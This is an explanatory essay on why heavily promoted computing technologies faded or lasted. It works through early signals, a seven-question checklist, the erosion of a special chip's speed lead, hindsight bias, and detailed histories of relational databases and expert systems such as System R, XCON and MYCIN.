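# Why some heavily promoted computing technologies faded and others lasted, and how present-day AI compares

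## What counts as an early signal

The Hypertext '91 conference rejected Tim Berners-Lee and Robert Cailliau's paper on the World Wide Web, and the specialists who saw their demonstration were unimpressed, as Noyes (2013) recounts on a website of CERN, the physics laboratory where the web began. In 2000 the analyst firm IDC forecast that sales of Itanium, a processor from Intel and Hewlett-Packard, would reach $28 billion in 2004 (The Register, *Intel and IDC at odds over Itanium's future*, 2004). IDC later reported that customers spent only $1.4 billion on Itanium servers that year (Redmond Channel Partner, *IDC Itanium 2 Poised for Takeoff*, 2006).

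The people who made these judgements knew their field, but they were badly wrong. Computing has a long record of such mistakes. Governments and companies promoted some technologies heavily and then dropped them, while experts dismissed others that billions of people now use. How much could an observer have known in time?

An answer has to rest on early signals, which are facts about a technology that people could observe before it had clearly succeeded or failed. Forecasts and referees' verdicts don't count because they are opinions, and such opinions have a poor record. In *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), Gaines called the industry's past forecasts notoriously wrong and cited one from 1974 that expected the computers of the 1980s to use magnetic bubbles and laser holography. Semiconductors improved faster than the forecaster had allowed for, and bubble memory lost to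 them.

A computing paradigm is a shared approach to building or programming computers, together with the standards by which its followers judge good work. Gaines took the word from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, to describe how Western researchers reorganised their work around the goals of Japan's Fifth Generation computer project within about three years of its announcement in 1981. Hype is promotion that promises more than anyone has yet demonstrated, and people can often recognise it at the time. In 1984, for example, Gaines asked whether enthusiasts were overselling the Fifth Generation as they had oversold AI in the 1960s, and whether a backlash would follow. But hype alone does not determine whether a technology lasts, since some oversold technologies later deliver.

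A technology has lasted if people still use it, or its direct descendants, for ordinary work long after the promotion ended. It has faded if they have stopped using it outside small niches. Press coverage is a poor guide to whether a technology has lasted or faded. Denrell and Kovács (2015) point out in *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* that an established practice may vanish from the business press while many firms still use it.

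### Technique, company and problem

"It failed" can mean that a technique did not work well enough, that the companies selling it went out of business or gave up, or that the problem it addressed went away. Any of these can happen without the others.

The ILLIAC IV, a University of Illinois supercomputer that ran 64 processing elements from a single stream of instructions, grew out of a 1962 project but did not enter service until 1975. It was not a successful product, but its technique outlived it. *Challenges in Generating the Next Computer Generation*, a 1985 essay by the computer designer Gordon Bell, credits the machine with advancing the understanding of parallel computing and stimulating commercial supercomputers, including the Cray 1. Intel's 432 processor also failed, but the company went on to dominate the industry with a different design. Bell faulted the 432 for its limited memory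 addressing and excessive overhead, and Intel dropped it in 1986.

It is harder to notice when the problem a technology solves goes away. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives the example of the chips inside phones and other devices, which perform a fixed set of tasks. Once such a chip is fast enough for those tasks, extra speed only adds expense and uses more energy. A firm that sells only speed then has nothing more to offer that customer, however good its engineering.

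### Seven cases and their judgement dates

The sample consists of seven technologies. Each has a judgement date, the year at which to assess it using only what people knew then.

| Judgement date | Technology | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Relational databases | Databases that hold data in tables and let users ask for what they want without spelling out how to find it |
| 1985 | Japan's Fifth Generation project | A government programme to build computers for reasoning with knowledge |
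| 1986 | Expert systems | Programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists |
| 1987 | The transputer | A British microprocessor designed to work in parallel with many copies of itself |
| 1993 | The web | Linked documents that anyone can publish and read over the internet |
| 1999 | VLIW processors and Itanium | Processors that carry out several operations packed into one very long instruction |
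| 2005 | Neural networks | Programs that learn from examples by adjusting connections between simple units |

The date matters because an assessment of the same technology can change from year to year. The future of neural networks was wide open in 2005 and largely decided by 2015. Fixing a date also recovers evidence that later accounts leave out. Bell's essay, for example, dates from 1985, the year chosen here for judging the Fifth Generation. Bell thought the Japanese effort was three to five years ahead of any American one and that Japan might already have won. Bell also complained that nobody had yet shown more than a few processors working effectively on a single problem, and the project depended on that ability. An observer in 1985 had to weigh both statements without knowing which would prove more important.

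A weakness of this method is that whoever picks the year already knows whether the technology lasted. Moving the date by two or three years could make the outcome look easier or harder to predict.

### The seven questions

The same questions go to every case:

1. **Do outsiders rely on it for real work?** Outsiders are people with no stake in its success. Carnegie-Mellon University built an experimental computer, C.mmp, from 16 linked processors, and Bell reports that it never went into production use, because by 1978 the university had other machines that were larger and easier to use.
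2. **Do its performance figures come from ordinary work?** The National Research Council notes that IBM's Power 7 processor could complete six instructions per clock cycle at its peak and Intel's Pentium four. On many real programs such chips sustained slightly more than one.
3. **Is it gaining on its rivals?** A technology can be ahead and losing ground, or behind and closing the gap.
4. **Does each further use cost less than the last?** If every new customer needs as much fresh handwork as the first, growth brings no savings.
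5. **Can users adopt it and keep what they have?**
6. **Have independent groups built working versions?** After Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study designed its early computer, six other laboratories built machines on the same plan. That is much better evidence than a second success by the inventors.
7. **Do users pay for it, or sponsors?** A sponsor can have reasons to pay that have nothing to do with use, and can lose interest halfway. Bell saw this danger in American university projects that hung on one researcher's enthusiasm for an architecture.

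This checklist comes from looking at the seven cases with their outcomes known, and it did not exist in 1979 or 1993. Its questions will therefore appear to explain those cases, which is no evidence that they work. A fair test would apply them to technologies that were not used to choose the questions.

### Keeping what users have

Adoption of a new processor depends partly on whether customers' existing programs can run on it. A processor can carry out only the instructions its designers built into it. Programmers mostly write in languages such as C or Java, and a program called a compiler translates their code into the processor's instructions. A processor with a new set of instructions therefore needs a new compiler, and how fast programs run on it depends partly on how good that compiler is. Customers who have only the translated version of a program usually cannot translate it again,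 so they must wait for the seller to release a new version.

Programs are one part of the installed base, which also includes the data, equipment and skills users already have. The National Research Council describes how this base grew around the personal computer. Successive general-purpose processors ran programs written in the same step-by-step style, so investment in software accumulated from one generation to the next. Eventually the industry had in effect standardised on one instruction set, Intel's x86, and one desktop operating system, Microsoft Windows. A rival design had to be good enough to outweigh everything buyers would lose by switching.

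### How a lead in speed shrinks

It also had to stay ahead. Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval. The interval has varied. Gaines reported a doubling every year from 1959 and about every 18 months between 1973 and 1984, while the National Research Council gave 1.5 to 2 years. The law covers only the number of transistors, but smaller transistors also switched faster, and for decades count and speed rose together.

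The main beneficiary was the commodity processor, a mass-produced general-purpose chip. Its large sales paid for rapid improvement, and better chips attracted more buyers. According to the National Research Council, other designs may have been technically superior for their own tasks, but cheap general-purpose processors kept improving and overtook them, which earned the personal computer the nickname "the killer micro".

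Suppose a company designs a special machine five times faster than the commodity chips of the day, and those chips double in speed every 18 months. If the special machine stays as it is, its lead after *t* years is

$$\text{lead}(t) = \frac{5}{2^{\,t/1.5}}$$

The lead falls to 1, meaning no lead, when *t* is about 3.5 years. If the project runs three years late with its design unchanged, commodity chips double in speed twice in the meantime, and the machine reaches the market only 5/4, or 1.25, times as fast as its rivals. The delay, which would be a nuisance in most industries, has used up nearly all the machine's advantage, and its rivals draw level within another six months.

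Something similar happened to the ILLIAC II, another Illinois machine. By Bell's account, it went into operation three years after significantly better computers were on sale. Bell concluded from such cases that a designer may do better to accept a slower, conservative technology if it gets the machine running sooner.

The arithmetic leaves out price and software, and it assumes that the maker never improves the machine. A maker who could match the commodity pace would keep the fivefold lead, but each redesign is expensive, and a specialist has few sales over which to spread the cost. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* calculates how many chips a maker must sell to recover the cost of development. When ordinary processors improved by 48% a year, a specialized chip 100 times faster had to sell about 83,000 units, and one twice as fast about a million. At 8% a year,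 the rate the article gives for 2008 to 2013, the thresholds fall to 15,000 and 81,000.

So the result depends heavily on how fast the commodity chips move, and that has changed. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fitted growth rates to published results on a standard processor benchmark. Performance grew by 26.2% a year on the 1992 version and 10.5% on the 2017 version. (The 1990s figure is well below 48% partly because the fit covers the whole range of systems and does not follow only the fastest.) For AI, however, the mass-market rival is now the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that performs many calculations at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years in 16-bit arithmetic, a lower-precision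 format common in AI. Putting these rates into the same calculation gives:

| Pace of the commodity rival | Years until a fivefold lead is gone | Lead left after a three-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 3.5 | 1.25 times |
| 48% a year (*The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*) | 4.1 | 1.5 times |
| 26.2% a year (Shape of Code, 1992 benchmark) | 6.9 | 2.5 times |
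| 10.5% a year (Shape of Code, 2017 benchmark) | 16 | 3.7 times |
| Doubling every 1.43 years (Del Sozzo and colleagues, GPUs) | 3.3 | 1.2 times |

A special chip can now stay ahead of an ordinary processor for many years, then, because better manufacturing no longer helps general-purpose designs as much as it once did. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) cites a finding that moving several generations ahead, from the manufacturing process labelled 12 nanometres to the one labelled 3, speeds up the main type of AI model by at most 2.9 times, where Moore's law would have predicted eight. A special chip competing with a GPU faces roughly the conditions of the 1980s and 1990s. The GPU figures are for peak arithmetic, though, and memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, so programs that spend their time waiting for data will have gained less.

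### Knowing how it ended

The calculation makes the fate of special-purpose machines look obvious, but that impression may come from hindsight bias. This is the tendency of people who know an outcome to believe it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; first published in 1975) reports the classic experiment. Students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some were not told the result, while others read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, which for most of them was false. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory an average chance of 33.8%, compared with 57.2% among those told that the British had won. In all 24 such comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher chance if they had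 been told it happened, with an average difference of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff's second result is more troubling for early signals, because knowing the ending changed which facts looked like signals. Students rated how relevant each fact in the story was on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses was rated 5.78 by students who believed the British had won and 4.11 by those who believed the Gurkas had won. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Asking people to answer as if they did not know the outcome did not remove this bias.

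Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a success with 890 participants in 2021 and two failures, in 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore less certain than its fame suggests. Judgement dates are still a simple precaution against it. They exclude facts that nobody had yet, but they cannot stop a reader who knows that Itanium failed from giving extra weight to every warning about it.

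Selection bias enters earlier, with the choice of cases. All seven technologies became prominent enough to leave an extensive record of praise, doubt or both, and most ideas in computing never do. Denrell and Kovács measured the effect of this kind of selection using 662,868 words that first appeared in the *New York Times* after 1989. Only 3.28% of them drew ten or more mentions a year, so a study of fads that were once popular looks at an extreme tail. They found that studying such a tail overstates the effect of momentum, because a recent rise in popularity can seem to cause a further rise even when it has no effect. Popularity in a newspaper differs from progress in a laboratory, but of the seven questions, the one about gaining on rivals is the most exposed to this error. The sample also cannot be used to estimate how often heavily promoted technologies fade, because the proportion that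 did, four of seven, reflects who chose them.

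## Relational databases: slow at first, then the standard

In the late 1960s large organisations began to keep their records in database management systems, programs that store data and fetch it for other programs. IBM's IMS, from 1968, arranged records in a hierarchy, with each customer's orders beneath the customer, for example. An industry committee called CODASYL preferred a network, in which one record could belong to several groups at once. The leading advocate of the network approach was Charles Bachman, who had designed an early database system, IDS, at General Electric.

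In both kinds of database, stored links led from one record to the next, and a program found its data by following them. The programmer therefore had to know which links existed and where they went. Bachman named this job in the title of a 1973 lecture, "The Programmer as Navigator".

Edgar Codd, a mathematician at IBM's research laboratory in San Jose, wanted to move that knowledge out of the programs. In a 1970 paper he proposed keeping all data in relations. A relation over the sets $D_1$ to $D_n$ is a set of rows, each holding one value from every set:

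$$R \subseteq D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$$

In practice this is a table, and each row records a fact, such as that employee 3 is Cara and earns 95. Rows are linked only by values they share, such as a manager's number. The rows form a set, so their order has no meaning. Users describe the data they want, and the system works out how to retrieve it.

Chris Date, who promoted Codd's ideas inside IBM, recalled in the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Plenary 1* (2007) that the earlier products had no abstract model behind them. People attached the labels "hierarchical model" and "network model" afterwards. Codd separated the logical view of the data from its physical storage. This makes data independence possible, which means that programs keep working when the storage changes.

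### One question, asked both ways

Suppose a company has four employees.

| Number | Name | Salary | Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | 90 | none |
| 2 | Ben | 60 | 1 |
| 3 | Cara | 95 | 1 |
| 4 | Dev | 65 | 2 |

Which employees earn more than their managers? Cara and Dev do. In a network database, each manager's record might hold a link to the first person who reports to that manager, whose record links to the next. A program would follow the chain, roughly like this:

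```
for each manager M
    E = first employee on M's chain
    while E exists
        if E.salary > M.salary, print E.name
        E = next employee on M's chain
```

In SQL, the language that IBM researchers later developed for relational databases, the same question reads:

```
SELECT e.name
FROM employee e, employee m
WHERE e.manager = m.number
  AND e.salary > m.salary
```

The query uses the employee table twice, once for employees (e) and once for managers (m), and keeps the pairs that meet both conditions.

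Now the company changes its storage. It removes the managers' chains, links employees by office instead, and records each manager's number as a plain value. The first program fails at its second line, because the chain it follows no longer exists. Someone has to rewrite it to walk through the offices and look up each person's manager. The SQL query mentions no chain, so it runs unchanged and the system finds a new route. (Data independence has limits. If the company moved salaries into a separate table, the query would break too, unless the database offered a view, a virtual table that reproduces the old arrangement.)

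The sketch above makes the navigational program look simpler than it was. *The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997) is a transcript of a discussion among the people who built IBM's relational systems. One of them, Don Chamberlin, had been his group's expert on the CODASYL design and enjoyed its puzzles. At a talk by Codd, he realised that Codd could express in one line questions that needed five pages of CODASYL program.

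### The case against

A stored link takes a program straight to the next record, whereas a relational system has to match values. If it answered the question about managers by comparing every employee with every other, a company of 10,000 people would need 100 million comparisons. An index, like the one in a book, would cut this to 10,000 short lookups. With stored links, a programmer noticed such shortcuts and decided when to use them while writing the program. In 1970 nobody had shown that software could do this as well as a programmer could.

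The two camps debated in May 1974 at a conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Codd's side stressed simplicity and a mathematical foundation. The CODASYL side had products on sale and a reasonable technical case. A network can represent a hierarchy, and a network database without links is just a collection of flat files. As Irv Traiger of IBM described the argument in McJones's transcript, anyone who wanted a better query language could add one. Customers would then not have needed a new kind of database.

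Date thinks the proceedings show that Codd won. Stu Schuster, who was in the audience, told the Computer History Museum that Codd's side relied on logic, and Bachman's on emotion and the fact that it had products. But Date had helped prepare Codd's case, and Schuster was doing research on relational databases, so neither was neutral. The debate could not settle the question of speed, because there was no full-scale relational system to test yet.

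### System R

IBM researchers in San Jose set out to build a relational database in 1973. Fewer than twenty people worked on their prototype, System R, at any one time, and it came to about 80,000 lines of code. *A History and Evaluation of System R* (Chamberlin and colleagues, 1981), the team's own account, divides the work into three phases.

Phase Zero, in 1974 and 1975, tested the query language on top of an existing storage program. To save space, that program stored each value, such as a job title, only once and filled the records with pointers to it. Traiger explains in *System R*, a chapter of the reunion transcript, that fetching a single employee meant following one pointer after another. IMS kept the values in the record, and the team decided to do the same.

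Phase One, in 1976 and 1977, produced the full multi-user system. Its most important part was the optimizer, which did the navigator's job. It estimated how much work each possible route to an answer would take and picked the one that took the least. The number of routes grows quickly with the number of tables, and ten tables can be combined in 10!, or 3,628,800, orders. The optimizer avoided examining most of these. Broadly, it kept only the way of combining each group of tables that took the least work, and ten tables form 1,023 groups.

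Early versions also interpreted each query, working out what to do every time it ran. Raymond Lorie, one of the researchers, showed that the system could compile a query once into a short machine program and reuse it. The team threw out a large amount of code and started again. If someone removed an index that a compiled query used, the system recompiled the query. Chamberlin credited compilation with making relational databases fast enough for others to accept.

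Letting software choose how to find the data also led to new kinds of error. One test query was meant to give a 10% raise to everyone earning less than $25,000. The optimizer chose to find these employees through an index sorted by salary, but each raise moved the employee further along the index, where the query found the same person again. The query stopped only when everyone earned at least $25,000. The researchers discussed the bug on 31 October, and database engineers still call it the Halloween problem.

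The team evaluated System R in Phase Two, during 1978 and 1979. Pratt & Whitney had installed it in 1977 to track jet engine parts. Upjohn, a drug company, used it to store clinical experiment results, and Boeing joined later. The 1981 account reports databases of under 200 megabytes, usually with fewer than ten people using them at once, and slow responses to complicated queries that combined several tables. It also criticizes the recovery method, which scattered related records by writing each changed page of data to a new place on the disk. McJones's transcript adds that there were 251 bug reports, of which the team fixed 71%, and about 160 user requests still open at the end. Chamberlin doubted that the trials had really tested the features for many simultaneous users.

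The best evidence on speed came from a test called ET1, which imitates a simple bank transaction. System R needed about 50,000 machine instructions for it, counting each disk access as one. Mike Blasgen, who managed the project, said no database system of the time could do better on such routine transactions. The result was promising, but Blasgen had written the relational version of the test himself and admitted taking liberties with it. IMS kept each account's records in order as they arrived, whereas his version sorted them only when the bill was due.

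### Copies outside IBM, hesitation within

Michael Stonebraker, Eugene Wong and a few students at the University of California, Berkeley, built a second relational system, Ingres, at the same time. By 1975 it could answer queries on a small computer but could not yet change the data. It ran on Unix, an operating system that was spreading through universities. Jerry Held, who led the first version, told the Computer History Museum that about 200 universities soon had a copy. Because Ingres used its own query language and optimizer, its success was evidence for Codd's model as a whole, not just for IBM's implementation.

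Oracle's database grew out of research that IBM had published. IBM's System R team had published the full grammar of its language because a journal referee insisted. Larry Ellison, whose company later took the name Oracle, read the papers and called to ask for IBM's error codes so his product would match them. According to *System R*, IBM refused because the codes were the only confidential part. Oracle began selling its database in about 1979, before IBM had an SQL product of its own.

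Oracle was not a good database at first. Roger Bamford, who joined the company in 1984, recalled that customers copied out all their data every day because they expected the system to corrupt it. They tolerated this because they used Oracle to analyze data rather than to process transactions. Early customers thus used relational systems for work that suited them and overlooked their weaknesses.

IBM had less reason to hurry, because IMS helped it sell a great deal of hardware. Its development laboratory was planning an ambitious successor to IMS called Eagle, which would put a network design first. The laboratory officially discounted System R. Jim Gray, one of System R's main designers, bet a manager that IBM would never ship the planned replacement for IMS. The researchers got their first product out because a mid-range database had sold poorly, so its managers were free to replace it with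 System R's code. IBM announced the result, SQL/DS, in 1981. By then Eagle had collapsed, and a small group's backup plan had taken its place. That plan became DB2, which IBM announced in 1983 and made generally available in 1985.

Blasgen believed that IBM would have ignored the work if the team had not published it. Much of IBM's reluctance came from protecting its income, though an observer in the 1970s could easily have mistaken it for a technical judgment.

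### How the gap closed

DB2 was slower than IMS. Roger Miller, who worked on DB2, recalled that its first release used roughly twice as many instructions per transaction as IMS. On a machine that executes a million instructions a second, doubling a transaction from 50,000 instructions to 100,000 cuts the maximum rate from 20 transactions a second to 10. The second release, in 1986, used about one and a half times as many instructions as IMS. These figures are an engineer's recollections of instruction counts, not measured throughput, but they don't fit well with the claim that System R had already matched the best systems.

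Customers with modest numbers of transactions accepted the remaining performance gap because DB2 saved programmers work. When an IMS project needed another index, programmers had to rewrite their programs to use it, whereas with DB2 they only had to recompile. Cheaper hardware strengthened this advantage every year. A faster processor speeds up IMS and DB2 alike, so their relative speed stays the same, but DB2's extra instructions cost less to run while programmers' time gets no cheaper. Josephine Cheng, another DB2 developer, remembered coming in at weekends at the start of the decade because computer time then cost more than salaries.

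After that, the relational companies competed with one another. Ken Jacobs of Oracle told the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007) that 100 transactions a minute was a lot when standard benchmarks were new, and that the record had since passed a million. The price fell from hundreds of dollars for each transaction per minute to about 78 cents. Much of the improvement came from better hardware, especially disks. These figures compare relational systems only with each other, so they cannot show when relational systems overtook IMS.

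### The challenge from object databases

By about 1990 many programmers were using object-oriented languages, in which a program holds its data as objects that point to one another. To store these objects in a relational database, a program had to split them into rows and reassemble them later. An object database stored them as they were, including the pointers. Five to seven companies started up to sell object databases, which seemed like the future. The industry had already moved from hierarchical to network to relational models, and Held recalled that people assumed another model must come next.

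Pioneers at the Computer History Museum workshop largely agreed on why most of these companies failed. Few applications needed what they sold. They had no common language, and an attempt to agree on one achieved little, whereas relational customers could take their SQL skills from one supplier to another. The relational companies also copied the most useful features. Informix bought Illustra, a company founded by Stonebraker, whose database let users define new types of data such as map locations, and Oracle and IBM added similar features. Bruce Lindsay, a System R veteran, also objected on principle. He saw object databases as a return to network databases because their stored pointers brought back the dependence that Codd had tried to remove.

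Relational systems still hold much of the world's business data in 2026. Oracle, MySQL, Microsoft SQL Server and PostgreSQL, a descendant of Ingres, are among the most widely used databases of any kind. Other designs serve particular needs, and SQL continues to gain features from them. The 2023 edition of the SQL standard, for example, added queries that follow links through a network.

### The seven questions in 1979

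In 1979 none of this had happened. IBM had not announced an SQL product, and Oracle was only starting to sell one.

| Question | Answer in 1979 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do outsiders rely on it for real work? | Beginning to | Pratt & Whitney and Upjohn kept real records in System R, as IBM's trial partners |
| Do its performance figures come from ordinary work? | Partly | ET1 imitated a common bank transaction, but the developers wrote and ran it |
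| Is it gaining on its rivals? | Yes | Compiled queries had removed much of the delay |
| Does each further use cost less than the last? | Yes | A new question took a few lines, and a new index required no rewriting |
| Can users adopt it and keep what they have? | No | Programs written for IMS could not run on it |
| Have independent groups built working versions? | Yes | Berkeley had Ingres, and Oracle worked from published papers |
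| Do users pay for it, or sponsors? | Mostly sponsors | IBM and research grants paid for nearly all the work |

The main complaint about relational databases was that they were slow, but this was a poor guide to whether they would last because engineers could remove much of the cause. By 1979, they had already eliminated two sources of delay, following pointers for every value and interpreting every query. The older systems had a weakness that was harder to fix. Their programs worked by following links, so they depended on the storage layout, and tuning could not change that. An observer could have seen this difference at the time, but it is much easier to see now, and Gray's bet shows that even a designer of System R could doubt the outcome.

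The fifth question wrongly suggested that relational databases would fade. Pratt & Whitney's report on its trial listed full support for IMS data and programs as the first aim, and IBM spent years trying to provide it. The attempt failed because 3% or 4% of old programs' requests would not work, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. A company might discover the fault only when it closed its books for the year. IBM gave up in about 1985, but DB2 still succeeded. Customers left their old programs on IMS and wrote new ones for DB2. Oracle, Ingres and others sold to users of smaller computers, on which IMS had never run.

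## Expert systems: working products that were hard to maintain

Expert systems had a much better record at their judgement date, 1986, than relational databases had in 1979, when hardly anyone outside IBM and a few universities used a relational database. Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, was using an expert system on nearly every order for its VAX computers. Yet by 1992 companies had stopped using most of the early commercial systems, and many of the firms that sold the tools had failed or reorganized.

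An expert system is a program that gives advice on a narrow subject, as a human specialist might. The Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, a text for a 1985–86 exhibition, explains that the program's knowledge consists of hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which its builders derive from conversations with specialists.

### How the rules work

A rule-based system has three parts. Working memory holds the facts of the current case, the knowledge base holds the rules, and the inference engine applies the rules to the facts. John McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how this worked in the program that he and others at Carnegie-Mellon University built for Digital. On each cycle, the engine finds the rules whose conditions all hold in working memory and carries out one of them. That changes the facts, so different rules fit on the next cycle. If one rule uses all the facts that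 another uses and more, the engine picks the more specific one, on the assumption that it suits the situation better.

An expert system's inference engine works out the order of the steps, which the programmer fixes in a conventional program. So in principle, a specialist can state one piece of knowledge at a time, and a "knowledge engineer" can add it as a rule without changing the rest.

In practice, adding a new rule can change what the old ones do. A toy example is a system that fits cards into computer cabinets with two slots each.

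```
Rule 1: IF a card has no slot AND a slot is free
        THEN put the card in the slot
Rule 2: IF a card has no slot AND no slot is free
        THEN add a cabinet to the order
```

A customer orders a disk controller, a terminal card and one cabinet. Rule 1 applies twice, giving each card a slot, and the engine stops because no more rules apply. Then a specialist mentions that disk controllers overheat without a fan, so the knowledge engineer adds a third rule.

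```
Rule 3: IF a disk controller has no slot AND a slot is free
           AND the order has no fan
        THEN put a fan in the slot
```

Given the same order, the engine now chooses Rule 3 over Rule 1 for the disk controller because Rule 3 is more specific. The fan takes the first slot, one card takes the second, and no slot is left for the other card. Rule 2, which did nothing before, now adds a second cabinet, so the advice about cooling has raised the customer's bill.

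An obvious fix is to add a fourth rule that removes any empty cabinet the customer did not ask for. But if the engine applies this rule right after Rule 2 adds the cabinet, Rule 2 will add it again, and the program will never finish.

The number of pairs of rules that might interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of rules:

$$\text{pairs} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

Four rules form 6 pairs, 850 form about 361,000, and 6,200 form about 19 million. A sensible designer groups the rules by subtask, as McDermott did, so most of these pairs never interact, but somebody has to know which ones do.

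### XCON at Digital

Digital let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique. A typical VAX system had about 90 components, and staff called technical editors had to add whatever was missing and work out where everything went. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) report in *Expert Systems* that three attempts to automate this work with conventional programs had failed, partly because the programs were so hard to change.

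McDermott's prototype, R1, took about three months of one person's work and could configure simple orders by April 1979. McDermott then gave it harder orders and showed the results to specialists. When they found a mistake, they explained what the program should have done and usually mentioned other knowledge it needed. In five months the number of rules tripled from 250 to 750, so handling special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task.

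That autumn, six specialists checked R1's work on the 50 most recent orders. They found 12 mistakes, 10 of them in details that human configurers did not work out at all. Digital put the program into regular use in January 1980 and later renamed it XCON.

XCON at first performed worse in the factories than the test had suggested. From May to December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although people had expected XCON to get at least 90% right. The reports divided fairly evenly into five kinds. Two of these, errors in the data typed in and mistakes by the person reporting, were not XCON's fault, so very roughly a quarter of orders had problems caused by its rules or parts list. McDermott's explanation was that XCON had still processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

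XCON's performance improved, but the program kept growing. Stephen Polit of Digital wrote in *R1 And Beyond* (1984) that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie-Mellon, before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that about half of the rules changed every year and that XCON was becoming harder to change.

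| Date | Rules | State of the program | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype for simple orders | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | Ready for testing on real orders | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewritten, with less duplication | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | Also planned floor layouts and met customers' special requirements | McDermott |
| 1984 | 2,500 | Configured all VAX-11 systems made in the United States | Polit |
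| 1986 | about 3,500 | Also configured the more complicated PDP-11 computers | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Digital was writing a successor in a new language | Soloway and colleagues |

The jump in the last row is suspiciously large for one year, so the 1986 article may have used an older count. If half of the 6,200 rules changed each year, staff changed about 60 a week.

Some of this work would have been necessary with any technique, because any program that configured Digital's products would have had to change whenever the products did. Bobrow and colleagues estimate that about half of the rules added after the prototype corrected or refined what XCON already did, about 35% covered new types of computer, and about 15% extended the task, for example to laying out cables.

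Accounts differ on how easy XCON was to change. McDermott wrote that adding major new abilities had required virtually no change to the existing rules. Jerry, who worked on moving XCON from the university to Digital, described more trouble in a reader comment on Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's recollections of the period. In Jerry's account, new rules regularly sent the program into endless loops that each took hours to find and fix. To prevent this, the developers gave the rules a kind of clock that forced them to run in a set order, which defeated much of the purpose of having an engine choose which rule to run. This is one person's memory, decades later, but McDermott also admitted that adding knowledge piece by piece tends to produce a convoluted set of rules, and he rewrote the whole program within its first year of use.

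XCON was worth the trouble. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that by 1986 the system had processed 80,000 orders with 95% to 98% accuracy and was estimated to save Digital $25 million a year. A University of Auckland course text repeats Digital's claim of about $40 million. The savings were plausible because customers paid only once their machines worked, and a missing part could delay payment. Bobrow and colleagues put the development effort at more than 50 person-years. At a generous $100,000 each, that comes to about $5 million, a fifth of the lower estimate of annual savings.

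### MYCIN, the doctors' adviser

Stanford University's MYCIN, the best-known expert system in research, was developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on which antibiotics to give patients with serious infections. Specialists were scarce, and doctors often had to start treatment before the laboratory results were complete (*Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning*, 2026). MYCIN worked backwards from possible conclusions, looking for rules that could establish them and asking the doctor for any facts it lacked.

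In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published an evaluation of MYCIN. Eight outside specialists judged treatments for ten meningitis patients without knowing who had proposed them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five infectious-disease specialists on Stanford's faculty. Ten cases is a small sample, but the test was fair, and MYCIN performed about as well as the experts.

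Doctors never used MYCIN routinely. A consultation could take half an hour of typing on a research computer that wasn't connected to the hospital's records, and it was unclear who would be responsible for a mistake. Faulty rules were also hard to trace. *Advanced Information Systems* describes TEIRESIAS, a second expert system that MYCIN's developers added to explain its decisions and help doctors correct its rules.

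### What happened to the early systems

XCON and MYCIN are famous, so they are a poor guide to ordinary expert systems. The best evidence on the rest comes from *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995). Gill used a telephone survey to locate an important subset of the commercial applications catalogued in 1987, and collected detailed information on each. Between 1987 and 1992, companies abandoned most of these systems or let them fall into disuse, while about a third continued to thrive.

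The reasons were more surprising. Gill found that the systems' short lives were not generally due to failure to meet their technical or economic objectives. The most important factors appeared to be managerial:

- Users did not accept the system.
- The company could not keep the developers.
- The move from development to maintenance went badly.
- The organization's priorities changed.

This study followed up systems that people had already presented as successes, so the survival rate for all expert systems that companies started was probably lower. People may also find it easier to tell an interviewer that priorities changed than that their system gave bad advice.

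One such failure happened at Mary Kay Cosmetics, where university students in the 1990s built an expert system for choosing packaging that would not react with its contents. *Death of an expert system* (Vedder, Van Dyke and Prybutok, 2002) reports that the system cost the company $11,000, had just over 40 rules, and cut about four weeks from each packaging decision. None of the packages designed with it had a reported flaw, and the packaging team came to trust it so much that they met only to approve its answers. Then the director who had championed it left. When the team needed new rules, nobody at the company knew how to add them, so the team went back to making the decisions in meetings.

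Vedder and colleagues blame management, so it would count as a managerial failure in Gill's terms. But it was also a maintenance failure, and two of Gill's four factors are closely related to maintenance. A company can go on using a finished product for years after losing its developers, but a set of rules about a changing business starts to go out of date the day they leave. So the technique may still be partly to blame, though Gill's findings suggest that better-organized companies could have kept many more systems going.

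### Did brittleness kill the field?

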